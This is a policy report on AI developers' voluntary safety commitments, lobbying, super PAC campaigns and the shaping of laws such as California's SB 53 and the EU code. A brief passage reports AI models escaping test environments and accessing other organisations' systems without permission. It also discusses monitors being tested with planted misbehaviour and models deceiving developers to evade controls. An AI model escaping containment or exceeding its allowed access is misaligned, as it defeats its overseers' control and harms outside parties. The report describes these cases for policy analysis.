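Accepting a lower score is more convincing than a statement of principle because rivals can advertise a higher one. Limiting what a model learns before release also suits a model whose weights are public, as Kimi's have been since November, because the developer can't monitor or recall copies that others run on their own computers. Someone with enough skill and data could still retrain the model to restore what Moonshot removed.

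Kimi's predecessor had scored 33% on the same test, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement, and the new model is still much better at hacking than the old one. Moonshot is not among the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments, so this change in practice is not evidence that those commitments worked.

### Has any of this prevented harm?

No published evidence shows that a voluntary commitment prevented a particular harm. Such evidence would be hard to find, because someone who gives up on making a weapon after a model refuses to help leaves little trace. A company may know how many dangerous requests its filters blocked, but not how many came from people who were serious, or who would have failed anyway. The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the commitments worked, since earlier models may not have been capable of causing one.

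Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed tests in which models got out of the environments meant to contain them. All three companies had published safety frameworks by then. The frameworks did not prevent every loss of control, but these cases don't show how many more would have happened without them.

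The number of disclosed incidents is also a poor measure of safety, because a company that monitors more of its agents will find more misbehaviour. OpenAI's count could rise because its wider monitoring is working, and a company that reports what it finds could look more dangerous than one that never checks.

Outside researchers could get closer to an answer by planting known misbehaviour in a company's systems and measuring how much of it the monitors catch. If METR and Redwood repeated their test on OpenAI's expanded system, they could see whether the gaps they reported have closed. Such tests would still measure how well a safeguard works rather than how much harm it prevents, but they would not require trusting the company's own account or waiting for another attack.

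## What have AI developers lobbied and campaigned for as laws came closer?

While AI developers wrote and revised their voluntary commitments, they also lobbied over the laws that might replace them. From 2025, some of their executives and investors also funded election campaigns. A company's requests to legislators did not always match its public statements. Developers also increasingly worked against each other.

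### How much developers spend on lobbying

Frontier developers account for a small share of AI lobbying. Tanglis and O'Grady counted 1,672 pairings of a lobbyist with a client on AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles in 2022, and 6,110 in 2025. A lobbyist with five clients counts five times. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together made up less than 3% of the 2025 total, though trade associations also lobbied for them. Businesses and their trade groups made up 82%, and unions, universities and campaign groups made up the rest.

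Companies must report each quarter how much they spent on federal lobbying and which subjects they raised, but not how much went to each subject or which side they took. Any estimate of spending on AI lobbying, such as the record $130 million for 2025 in Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power* (2026), therefore requires a judgement about how much of a large company's total to count. OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals are easier to interpret because AI is their whole business.

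| Federal lobbying in 2026, millions of dollars | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | about 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The second-quarter figures come mainly from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the *Financial Times*, minus the second-quarter figures. Anthropic spent more in those six months than in all of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent a record $3.17 million in the second quarter, according to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.99 million.

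Project On Government Oversight reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. Its count seems to be broader than Stan's, because it implies that Nvidia spent nearly $3 million in the second quarter, while Stan reports that Anthropic spent about $2 million and Nvidia spent less. Gold's figure for Meta is almost unchanged from the second quarter.

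The subjects they lobbied on also varied. Axios reports that Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity, safety standards and military procurement, among other things. OpenAI listed copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy, and Meta's subjects included child safety and energy. Some of this lobbying had little to do with safety legislation. In June, for example, Anthropic had an urgent reason to talk to officials after the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led the company to take models offline.

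### Where each company stood

The table sets out the positions of four developers on the main laws and proposals up to the end of 2025.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its 2025 code of practice | Argued that general-purpose models were not high-risk in themselves; signed the code | Signed the code | Google made the same argument as OpenAI and signed the code; Meta refused to sign |
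| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed it | Asked for narrower enforcement, then gave cautious support | Both opposed it |
| Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Had asked for federal pre-emption | Opposed the ban | Google had asked for federal pre-emption; the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for both pushed for the ban |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Wanted compliance with federal or EU arrangements to count; welcomed the final law | Endorsed it before it passed | Trade groups that include Google opposed it; Meta called the final law a positive step |
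| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Wanted it to match California's law; supported the final version | Thought it too broad at first; supported the final version | A group that Meta co-founded opposed it |

Elon Musk broke with most of the industry in 2024 by saying that California should probably pass SB 1047. In 2025, his company xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU code.

### OpenAI on licensing and the EU AI Act

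In May 2023, Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a federal licensing agency. About a week later, he said in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days.

OpenAI had been lobbying against parts of the Act since the previous year. *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed a seven-page paper that the company sent to European officials in September 2022. The paper opposed an amendment that would have classed systems such as ChatGPT and DALL-E as high-risk, a label that brings the Act's strictest duties. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", OpenAI wrote (quoted in eDiscovery Today, *OpenAI Lobbied*, 2023). Microsoft and Google had also argued that the duties should fall on businesses that use a model for a high-risk purpose, not on the company that built it.

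The draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the blanket label and gave makers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties. Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* concludes that the lobbying succeeded. OpenAI got what it asked for, but two much larger companies had asked for the same thing. One can also reasonably argue that the danger of a general-purpose model depends on its use. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act*, OpenAI told *Time* that EU policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

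Altman could have held both positions sincerely. The licence he supported would have applied to models above some level of capability, most of which did not exist yet, while the European label would have applied to products already on sale. But this also means that OpenAI privately resisted a burden it was about to face while publicly supporting one it might face later.

Altman's view of licensing has also changed with the political climate. In May 2025, when the Trump administration opposed new rules, he told another Senate hearing that requiring government approval before releases would be "disastrous". By December 2026, as pressure on Washington rose again, OpenAI was asking for strict limits. He may have had good reasons to change his mind each time. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong competing model in January 2025, which made delay look riskier, and the attack on Hugging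 Face in July 2026 made caution look more necessary. Still, a legislator who relied on OpenAI's 2023 support for licensing would have lost it when a bill most needed allies.

### California and New York

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue those that did not. OpenAI wrote to the bill's sponsor in August 2024 that Congress should regulate the safety of frontier models and that the bill could drive companies out of California. Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, objected that developers could be liable for what other people did with their models.

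Anthropic first asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency from the bill and to limit penalties for companies whose models had not yet caused harm. After legislators made many of the changes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Anthropic weakened the bill before supporting it, but it requested the changes in a published letter, so the bill's other supporters could respond.

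Newsom vetoed the bill, partly at the urging of OpenAI's lobbyists, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. The following year, SB 53 took a lighter approach based on published safety frameworks and incident reports. OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU code or reached a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already done both, so under its proposal the law would have added little to its duties. The final version has a much narrower provision that lets the state accept federal rules in place of its own for incident reports.

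New York's RAISE Act changed more between passage and signature. The version legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the bill close to California's law. The version she signed in December dropped the ban and lowered the maximum penalty to $3 million.

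Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode, told Politico that OpenAI had worked to weaken both California bills and had pressed Hochul to align New York's law with California's. Calvin opposes the company, which subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on SB 53. But Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, gave a similar account, saying that OpenAI had been particularly successful in shaping both states' laws through the governors, who worried that strict rules might cost their states business.

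Agreement between two adversaries is better evidence than either account alone, though a lobbyist gains by claiming influence and a campaigner gains by blaming it. Newsom's spokesperson denied that anyone had "an outsized seat at this table". Neither adversary's account shows how different the outcome would have been without OpenAI. Hochul had her own reasons to copy a law that the country's largest technology companies had already accepted.

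### From federal pre-emption to a state-by-state campaign

In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the White House that the federal government override state AI laws and rely on a voluntary partnership with developers. This was an attempt to forestall regulation, because it would have removed the duties in state laws without imposing new ones. Google also asked the federal government to pre-empt state rules on frontier models.

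Amodei opposed the ten-year ban on state laws that Congress considered that summer. He argued in *The New York Times* that AI was changing too quickly for such a long ban, and proposed a national law requiring developers to publish how they test for and reduce serious risks. He too ultimately wanted a national standard, but he wanted Congress to write it before blocking state laws.

After the ban failed, OpenAI tried another way to get uniform rules. In the spring of 2026, Lehane told Politico that the company was asking large states to copy each other's laws until they amounted to a national standard. He called the plan "reverse federalism" and took the idea from data privacy, where technology lobbyists had won nearly identical laws in many states while Congress failed to pass one of its own. Most of those laws did not let people sue, which is why privacy campaigners disliked them.

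Lehane next targeted Illinois, where OpenAI endorsed a bill that went further than California's by requiring outside audits. Calvin had expected the company to ask for the audit requirement to be removed, and called its support a pleasant surprise. This is the clearest case of OpenAI publicly supporting a duty it didn't already have under American law. But like the laws in California and New York, the bill created little new liability for catastrophic harm.

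Lehane explained that these states were going to regulate anyway and that the only question was how. He also thought relatively strong safety rules could halt or reverse the public's growing opposition to AI. This fits Bonardi and Keim's view that a company has to change its approach once voters care about an issue. OpenAI's support for audits may therefore depend partly on how worried the public remains.

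### Two networks of super PACs

The super PAC network Leading the Future has run the best-funded campaign against state AI laws. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state law. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes the industry's argument that fifty sets of rules would slow development and help China. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave the network $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million.

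Its main opponent, Public First, received $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Sledge adds that Anthropic's money went to an associated nonprofit, on condition that it not pay for elections, and that Amodei personally gave $1 million. The condition may limit election spending less than it seems to, since a grant for policy work can free other donors' money for campaigning.

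Both networks have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans, and neither accounts for all of the industry's political spending. Politico reported that super PACs with money from Meta and Google spent $10.7 million on ten California legislative races.

Campaign Legal Center estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. This total covers both sides of the argument, and not all of it reached a campaign. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

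Campaign Legal Center names OpenAI among the donors, along with Brockman and Altman. But OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 1, 2026) states that the company had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded committee. Campaign Legal Center may be treating the executives' gifts as the company's. The statement also does not mention nonprofits, which can spend on politics without naming their donors.

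OpenAI wrote that no outside political group spoke for it, that its president, Brockman, had donated in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor could see into its operations. There is no public evidence that this was untrue. But a state legislator considering sponsoring an AI bill might reasonably pay more attention to Brockman's $25 million than to the company's disclaimer. OpenAI could benefit if the donation made legislators more cautious, even if it never asked for that.

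*Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told staff in June that he felt terrible about how the super PAC Leading the Future kept reflecting on the company. The super PAC had expected another $25 million from him and his wife in 2026, but he said they had no plans to give more. In July, some of the company's employees announced a joint gift of over $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports stronger regulation.

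### The fight over Alex Bores

The two networks campaigned on opposite sides when Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a safely Democratic district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 primary. That is more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year.

Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that three sympathetic groups spent nearly $19 million in total. Money from the AI industry therefore favoured Bores, the author of an AI safety law, by about two to one. This contradicts a campaigner's complaint to Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation.

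Bores came a close second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could claim to have beaten the candidate it targeted, but the winner did not oppose regulation either. The attacks also helped make Bores and his law national news. Bores said the race showed that AI was no longer a minor or latent political issue.

The head of a technology trade group told Fortune (2026) in late June that this was the only contest so far in which the two sides had fought each other. Elsewhere, the networks mostly picked likely winners. According to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries by July, one had lost, and two had yet to face voters. Public First had won everywhere except in Bores's district.

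Win rates are weak evidence of a super PAC's influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that super PACs can raise their win rates by giving small sums to candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied, claimed a 92% success rate in 2026 but won only 10 of its 18 competitive races. Donations to safe incumbents may still buy goodwill, but the effect would show up in votes on bills rather than in election results.

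### A quieter autumn

In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that, based on the latest filings, the biggest spending could still come before the general election.

By October 26, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races and still had $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future put most of its money into safe seats. It also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

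A researcher at Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centres and feared for their jobs. Candidates had good reason to avoid the networks' help. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her Senate opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

A backlash is one possible explanation for the smaller spending, but there are others. The primary in Bores's district had used up a lot of money, and Brockman's second donation had not arrived. A super PAC can also keep money in reserve as a warning to the next Congress, and Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million. But a shortage of money would not explain why it avoided close races, where each dollar has the best chance of changing the result, and fear of harming its own candidates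 is a better explanation for that.

### What happened in November

The networks did badly in the competitive races they entered. The table uses results from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, and leaves out cryptocurrency money.

| Race | AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: at least $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
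| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Lost |
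| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Won |

Stan puts the spending on Graham at $4.8 million, the most the AI industry spent on a competitive general election race. Public First called the night's results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, though the table also lists one of Public First's own candidates among the losers.

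Party affiliation explains these results at least as well as AI does. Democrats won control of Congress, and six of the seven Republicans in the table lost, whichever network had supported or opposed them. Republicans whom a network backed in close races were likely to lose that year. Evans's defeat is equally weak evidence that voters wanted AI regulation.

The votes on data centres are more informative because they concerned the industry directly. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped Democrats in important races. But someone can oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills and have no opinion about licensing AI models.

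The elections made the super PACs less threatening to legislators, and so less useful to their donors. A network can influence legislators without spending money on their races if they fear that it will spend against them. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million helping to defeat one author of an AI law, but the seat went to another supporter of AI safety. An incumbent in a general election could now expect to benefit somewhat from being its target.

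### Why did the developers split?

The DILC model predicts that an industry will divide in phase 4, when a law starts to impose real costs, and that companies already prepared for it may ask for tougher rules to burden their rivals. The AI industry has divided, but the split began before phase 4. OpenAI and Anthropic took different sides on SB 1047 in 2024, when California was still in phase 3 and no American law imposed much cost on either company.

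The cost of complying doesn't explain it well either. OpenAI and Anthropic scored almost the same on their 2023 commitments and on their safety frameworks, so a law requiring companies to publish and follow such frameworks would have demanded similar changes from both. If readiness determined a company's position, OpenAI would have endorsed SB 53 as early as Anthropic did. The state laws also applied to both companies, so neither could use them to disadvantage the other much.

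The companies give other reasons:

- OpenAI says that it supports testing and strong safety standards but wants the same rules everywhere, preferably from Congress.
- Anthropic also prefers a federal law, but said when it endorsed SB 53 that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for one.
- Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many young companies as well as in OpenAI, argues that rules for AI models burden start-ups more than large companies, which can afford lawyers.
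- Meta said that the EU code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. It justified its super PAC in California by warning that state rules could hold back innovation.
- Google has argued for national rules and for regulating harmful uses of AI more than the development of models.

Some of these positions closely match commercial interests. In 2024, Meta gave away its model weights, so it had more to fear than its rivals from liability for other people's misuse. An investor with many start-ups gains from light rules even if one large developer could cope with stricter ones. Anthropic sells itself as the careful developer, so it benefits when a law based on safety frameworks signals to customers that such care matters. It also supports strict controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which would hold back Chinese competitors. That is a better example of raising rivals' costs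 than its support for SB 53.

Beliefs also seem to matter. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed about safety, before there was any AI law to fight over. In 2025 Anthropic opposed the ban on state laws, which put it at odds with an administration that had the power to restrict its products. The administration later did so, although nothing shows that Anthropic's opposition was the reason. The OpenAI employees who gave to the Guardrails Alliance are especially strong evidence, because many of them own a share of the company and would probably gain if it faced lighter rules. They gave much less than Brockman, who also works at OpenAI but supported the opposite side.

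OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions grew closer in 2026, when OpenAI accepted audits in Illinois and both companies called for slower development. Their interests had not obviously converged, but both faced more public hostility and a greater risk of stricter laws. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic supported binding rules early because of its beliefs, and political pressure later moved OpenAI closer to Anthropic's position. Leading the Future did not move with OpenAI, which suggests that its investors' interests differ from OpenAI's, even though its largest donors share ties to the company.

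### What to look for in Congress

None of the three main federal proposals in December 2026 would override stronger state laws, so none meets Leading the Future's central demand. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a release, which Altman recommended in 2023 but called disastrous in 2025. Another, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, which resembles the slower development that the largest laboratories endorsed in September.

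AI developers' public and private positions are most likely to differ on liability. OpenAI has supported state laws that require transparency and, in Illinois, audits, but those laws create little new liability for catastrophes. A company could praise the SAFE AI Act's safety goals while asking its sponsors to remove the clause on developers' liability.

Lobbying reports for the last three months of 2026 are due in January. They should show which bills each company raised, but won't show what it asked for. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, so anyone will be able to compare it with the bill its sponsors introduce. If the sponsors have removed or weakened the liability clause, reporters can ask them who requested the change.

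## How far have AI developers set the terms of the policy debate?

Agenda-setting is influence over what the problem is, which terms describe it and what kinds of remedy to consider. These decisions are made before there is a bill whose clauses lobbyists can try to change.

A company can define the problem, for example as a catastrophe that future models might cause or a race that its country might lose. It can supply the tests and vocabulary that officials use. It can also offer a remedy that already exists, which appeals to legislators with little time and few technical staff.

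Safety frameworks are the best case for tracing developers' influence on the debate, because they went from one company's website to state law in two years, and each step produced a text that can be compared with the others.

### From company policy to state law

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If tests showed that a model had reached a level, the company would add the matching precautions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months.

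The idea came partly from outside the companies. METR, then called ARC Evals, had been advising Anthropic and published its own general description of such policies the same month. It has compared companies' policies ever since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that every policy METR studied in 2024 used capability thresholds. Companies therefore shared a basic vocabulary before any law used it.

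At Seoul in May 2024, governments turned the practice into a joint promise with a deadline and brought in companies that had no framework. The companies still set the thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", according to the UK government. CSIS thinks the commitments were undemanding probably because governments had negotiated with the companies for weeks before the summit.

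The EU took a different approach. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, but it leaves most of the details to a code of practice. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names nine independent experts who led the working groups, including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned of catastrophic risks, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. A statement by the drafters on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes several rounds of drafting, with comments from developers, campaigners and independent experts.

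Companies can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but the Act still applies to them. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that a company that doesn't sign has to prove its compliance some other way, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

California's legislators openly based SB 53's reporting requirement on what developers were already doing. The bill's text, in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them report consistently or fully enough, so reporting should be mandatory.

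| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | California's SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the danger thresholds | The company | The company | The company |
| If the risk is too high | Do not develop or deploy the model | Go ahead only once the risk is acceptable | Follow the company's own framework |
| Outside testers | No firm duty | Required, with exceptions | The company says whether it used any |
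| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Penalty | None | Fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

### What the laws copied, added and left out

Both the EU code and SB 53 copied the basic structure of the company frameworks, in which a developer decides which capabilities would be dangerous, tests for them, adds safeguards and secures the model's weights. SB 53 requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they approach ten subjects, including responding to incidents and managing risks from models they use only internally, but it sets no minimum standard for those approaches.

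California added several requirements that were not in the Seoul text. The most important is that a large developer must now comply with its own framework. If it makes a material change, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. It also has to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and it can't retaliate against staff who report a serious danger.

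The EU code also requires developers to assess the risk of large-scale manipulation, which California's law leaves out, and normally to bring in outside evaluators for a new model. It recommends giving evaluators at least 20 working days with the model. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, judged that the code's safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices".

California's SB 53 leaves out the strongest promise companies made at Seoul, which was not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't keep below their thresholds. The law forbids a developer to release a dangerous model only if the developer's own framework does. CSIS found that a requirement for outside evaluators was added to the bill in July 2025 and removed before the final version. None of the newer state bills that CSIS examined included the power to shut a model down completely, one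 of the most disputed parts of SB 1047.

The definition of an incident is narrow too. Most incidents that developers must report to California involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. An attack like the one on Hugging Face in July 2026, which injured nobody, might therefore not count. The EU code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

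The laws also differ in how many models they cover. California's duties start at 10^26 computing operations in training, and the strictest apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's top tier starts at 10^25 operations. In May 2026, public estimates by the research group Epoch AI put three models above California's threshold and about fifteen between the two thresholds. The true number above California's threshold is probably higher, because developers often keep secret how much computing they use. Kodama and Chen list Google and Anthropic among the companies California regulates, though neither made any of the three models.

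### Did the developers choose the remedy?

The order of events fits agenda-setting, since developers had the remedy first and a legislature cited their practice as its reason for requiring it. But others wanted the same remedy, which weakens the argument. A California Legislature (2025) analysis lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sources: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Encode has been one of OpenAI's most persistent critics.

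CSIS describes the result as coevolution. Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and began work on the EU code soon after the governor vetoed it. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University helped lead the code's transparency group and write the expert report that preceded SB 53. Many of the same campaign groups, some funded by the same philanthropists, took part on both sides of the Atlantic, and the same few developers commented on everything. Most of the state bills use the computing threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order. A fairly small circle of companies, researchers and campaigners thus settled on the framework as the standard remedy, and it is hard to isolate the companies' influence. CSIS notes that people from poorer countries were largely absent from this circle.

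CSIS found that the most burdensome state proposals failed, while those that mirrored industry practice became law. Industry opposition helped remove mandatory outside evaluation from New York's RAISE Act. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the federal government had been persuaded to follow industry-centred expertise, and that much of the industry then fought SB 1047 even though it covered only a narrow class of models. If that is right, many companies preferred their own remedy to be voluntary.

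AI developers have not been able to keep the discussion on safety frameworks. Illinois approved mandatory outside audits in 2026, and the three main proposals before Congress in December all go beyond these frameworks. Developers seem to have had the most influence over the choice of remedy from 2023 to 2025, before Mythos and the summer's incidents gave legislators reasons to consider other remedies.

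Businesses in general did not try to keep AI regulation off the agenda in Europe. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 submissions to a European Commission consultation in 2020, the year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Businesses, campaign groups, unions and research institutes all expressed concern about AI and supported some mandatory requirements. But businesses were less worried than the other groups and wanted laxer rules, and the difference was greater in countries with stronger AI industries.

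The submissions show what these groups wanted but not whether they got it. They are also weak evidence about today's American developers, because they came from organisations in the EU two years before ChatGPT. They do show why a company's support for "regulation" reveals so little, since almost everyone supported it and disagreed only over how strict it should be.

### When safety research becomes an argument against rules

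In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) examine how technical work on safety and privacy can also weaken oversight. They start from the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 distinction between avoiding a law, as programmers were then doing by designing file-sharing software to get around copyright, and changing it, chiefly by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that companies can use technology for both.

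Their examples of avoidance mostly concern privacy. Federated learning, for instance, trains a model on data that stays on users' own devices. Google told the European Commission in 2021 that such techniques would make it difficult to show that training data met the draft AI Act's requirements. A method that protects users can therefore also make a company harder to inspect.

The most important example for changing the law is evaluation, the testing of models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's framework describes its evaluations as providing "strong evidence" of what a model can do. But in 2023 OpenAI told the US government that the science of evaluating AI risks was "nascent". Dario Amodei of Anthropic, writing about SB 1047, called this a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge see a loop in which the tests are considered good enough to support voluntary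 commitments but too immature for binding rules, so governments should invest in better tests, and that investment makes the voluntary system look more scientific.

Official testing can strengthen the loop if the public never sees the results. Yew and Judge cite reporting that Britain's AI Security Institute often doesn't disclose its findings, or whether a company acted on them, to protect security and commercial secrets.

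Yew and Judge make similar points about open-source models and alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final Act partly exempts it. Anthropic's "Constitutional AI" uses one model to judge another's answers against written principles. Yew and Judge report that a document from the European Parliament's archives said this method "ensures" that the AI follows its rules. No training method can guarantee that, and officials who believe otherwise may see less need for human oversight.

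Yew and Judge don't claim that these techniques fail to protect anyone, or that companies always have hidden motives. They mainly compare what companies said with what the law later contained, which doesn't establish that the companies' arguments shaped the law. For example, non-profits and small developers also wanted the open-source exemption.

The argument about immature science is also partly sound. A rough test can justify a precaution without being precise enough to decide whether a company has broken the law. But the argument can't justify leaving everything voluntary. A law can require developers to use the best tests available, explain the results and let outsiders check them, without setting a pass mark. The EU code does much of this, and SB 53 requires developers to explain the results. Amodei himself later gave the amended SB 1047 cautious support.

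### Who gives regulators their evidence?

A company could also set the agenda by supplying most of the evidence that officials read. US agencies regularly invite the public to comment on proposed rules or answer questions about a policy, and anyone can send in research. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines who sent in research on AI.

The researchers began with 208 search results from the government's official register and kept 40 dockets, the public files on a proposal or request for information, from ten agencies. All 40 concerned AI and led to some official response, such as a report or guidance. These dockets had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped the 10,452 that were under two pages long, most of them from individuals, along with duplicates and unreadable files, which left 2,664. They checked a language model's accuracy against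 more than 100 comments they had labelled by hand, then used it to extract every source that the comments cited. Longer comments cite more sources, so the comparisons between groups account for length.

Businesses cited fewer sources than any other group except individuals. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies and campaign groups all cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Companies mostly cited websites. Their trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as the companies did, which suggests that companies leave the legal argument to the associations.

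Businesses were no more likely than other commenters to cite their own work. More than half of the 779 commenters did so at least once, but 38 of them, including 13 campaign groups, ten businesses and nine universities, made 55% of all such citations. About 42% of the research that commenters cited had not yet been peer reviewed. That share was 64% when businesses cited their own research and 39% when universities cited theirs.

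Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea that industry overwhelms regulators with technical information. That is a fair reading, but their "business" group includes every kind of company, and frontier developers are a small part of it. Developers also publish many of their safety reports on their own websites, so the study would tend to count these reports as websites, not research. Tran and colleagues didn't measure whether any citation changed an official's mind. They note that industry can also be heard through lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. A developer that briefs officials on an unreleased model can give them evidence nobody else can supply, and doesn't need citations to do so.

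### Does catastrophic risk crowd out present harms?

Some critics think developers have already won the policy debate by persuading governments to worry about the wrong dangers. They argue that if "AI safety" means preventing a future catastrophe, officials will neglect discrimination, exploitation and other harms that AI products already cause. In *AI Safety*, Deepak P. (2024) points out that governments and corporations have dominated the discussion of safety, and worries that harmful systems could acquire "a veneer of safety".

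SB 53 gives this criticism some support. Because the law covers only harm on a huge scale, a developer could comply while its chatbot treated thousands of people unfairly. The EU code is broader because developers who follow it also consider risks to fundamental rights.

*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) has the best data on which risks companies neglect. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched technical documents on seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, and papers at leading AI conferences for mentions of different risks between 2022 and 2025. They found hardly any mentions of addiction to chatbots or of deskilling, where people lose abilities they hand over to AI. In 2025, only about 10 of roughly 18,000 conference papers dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health.

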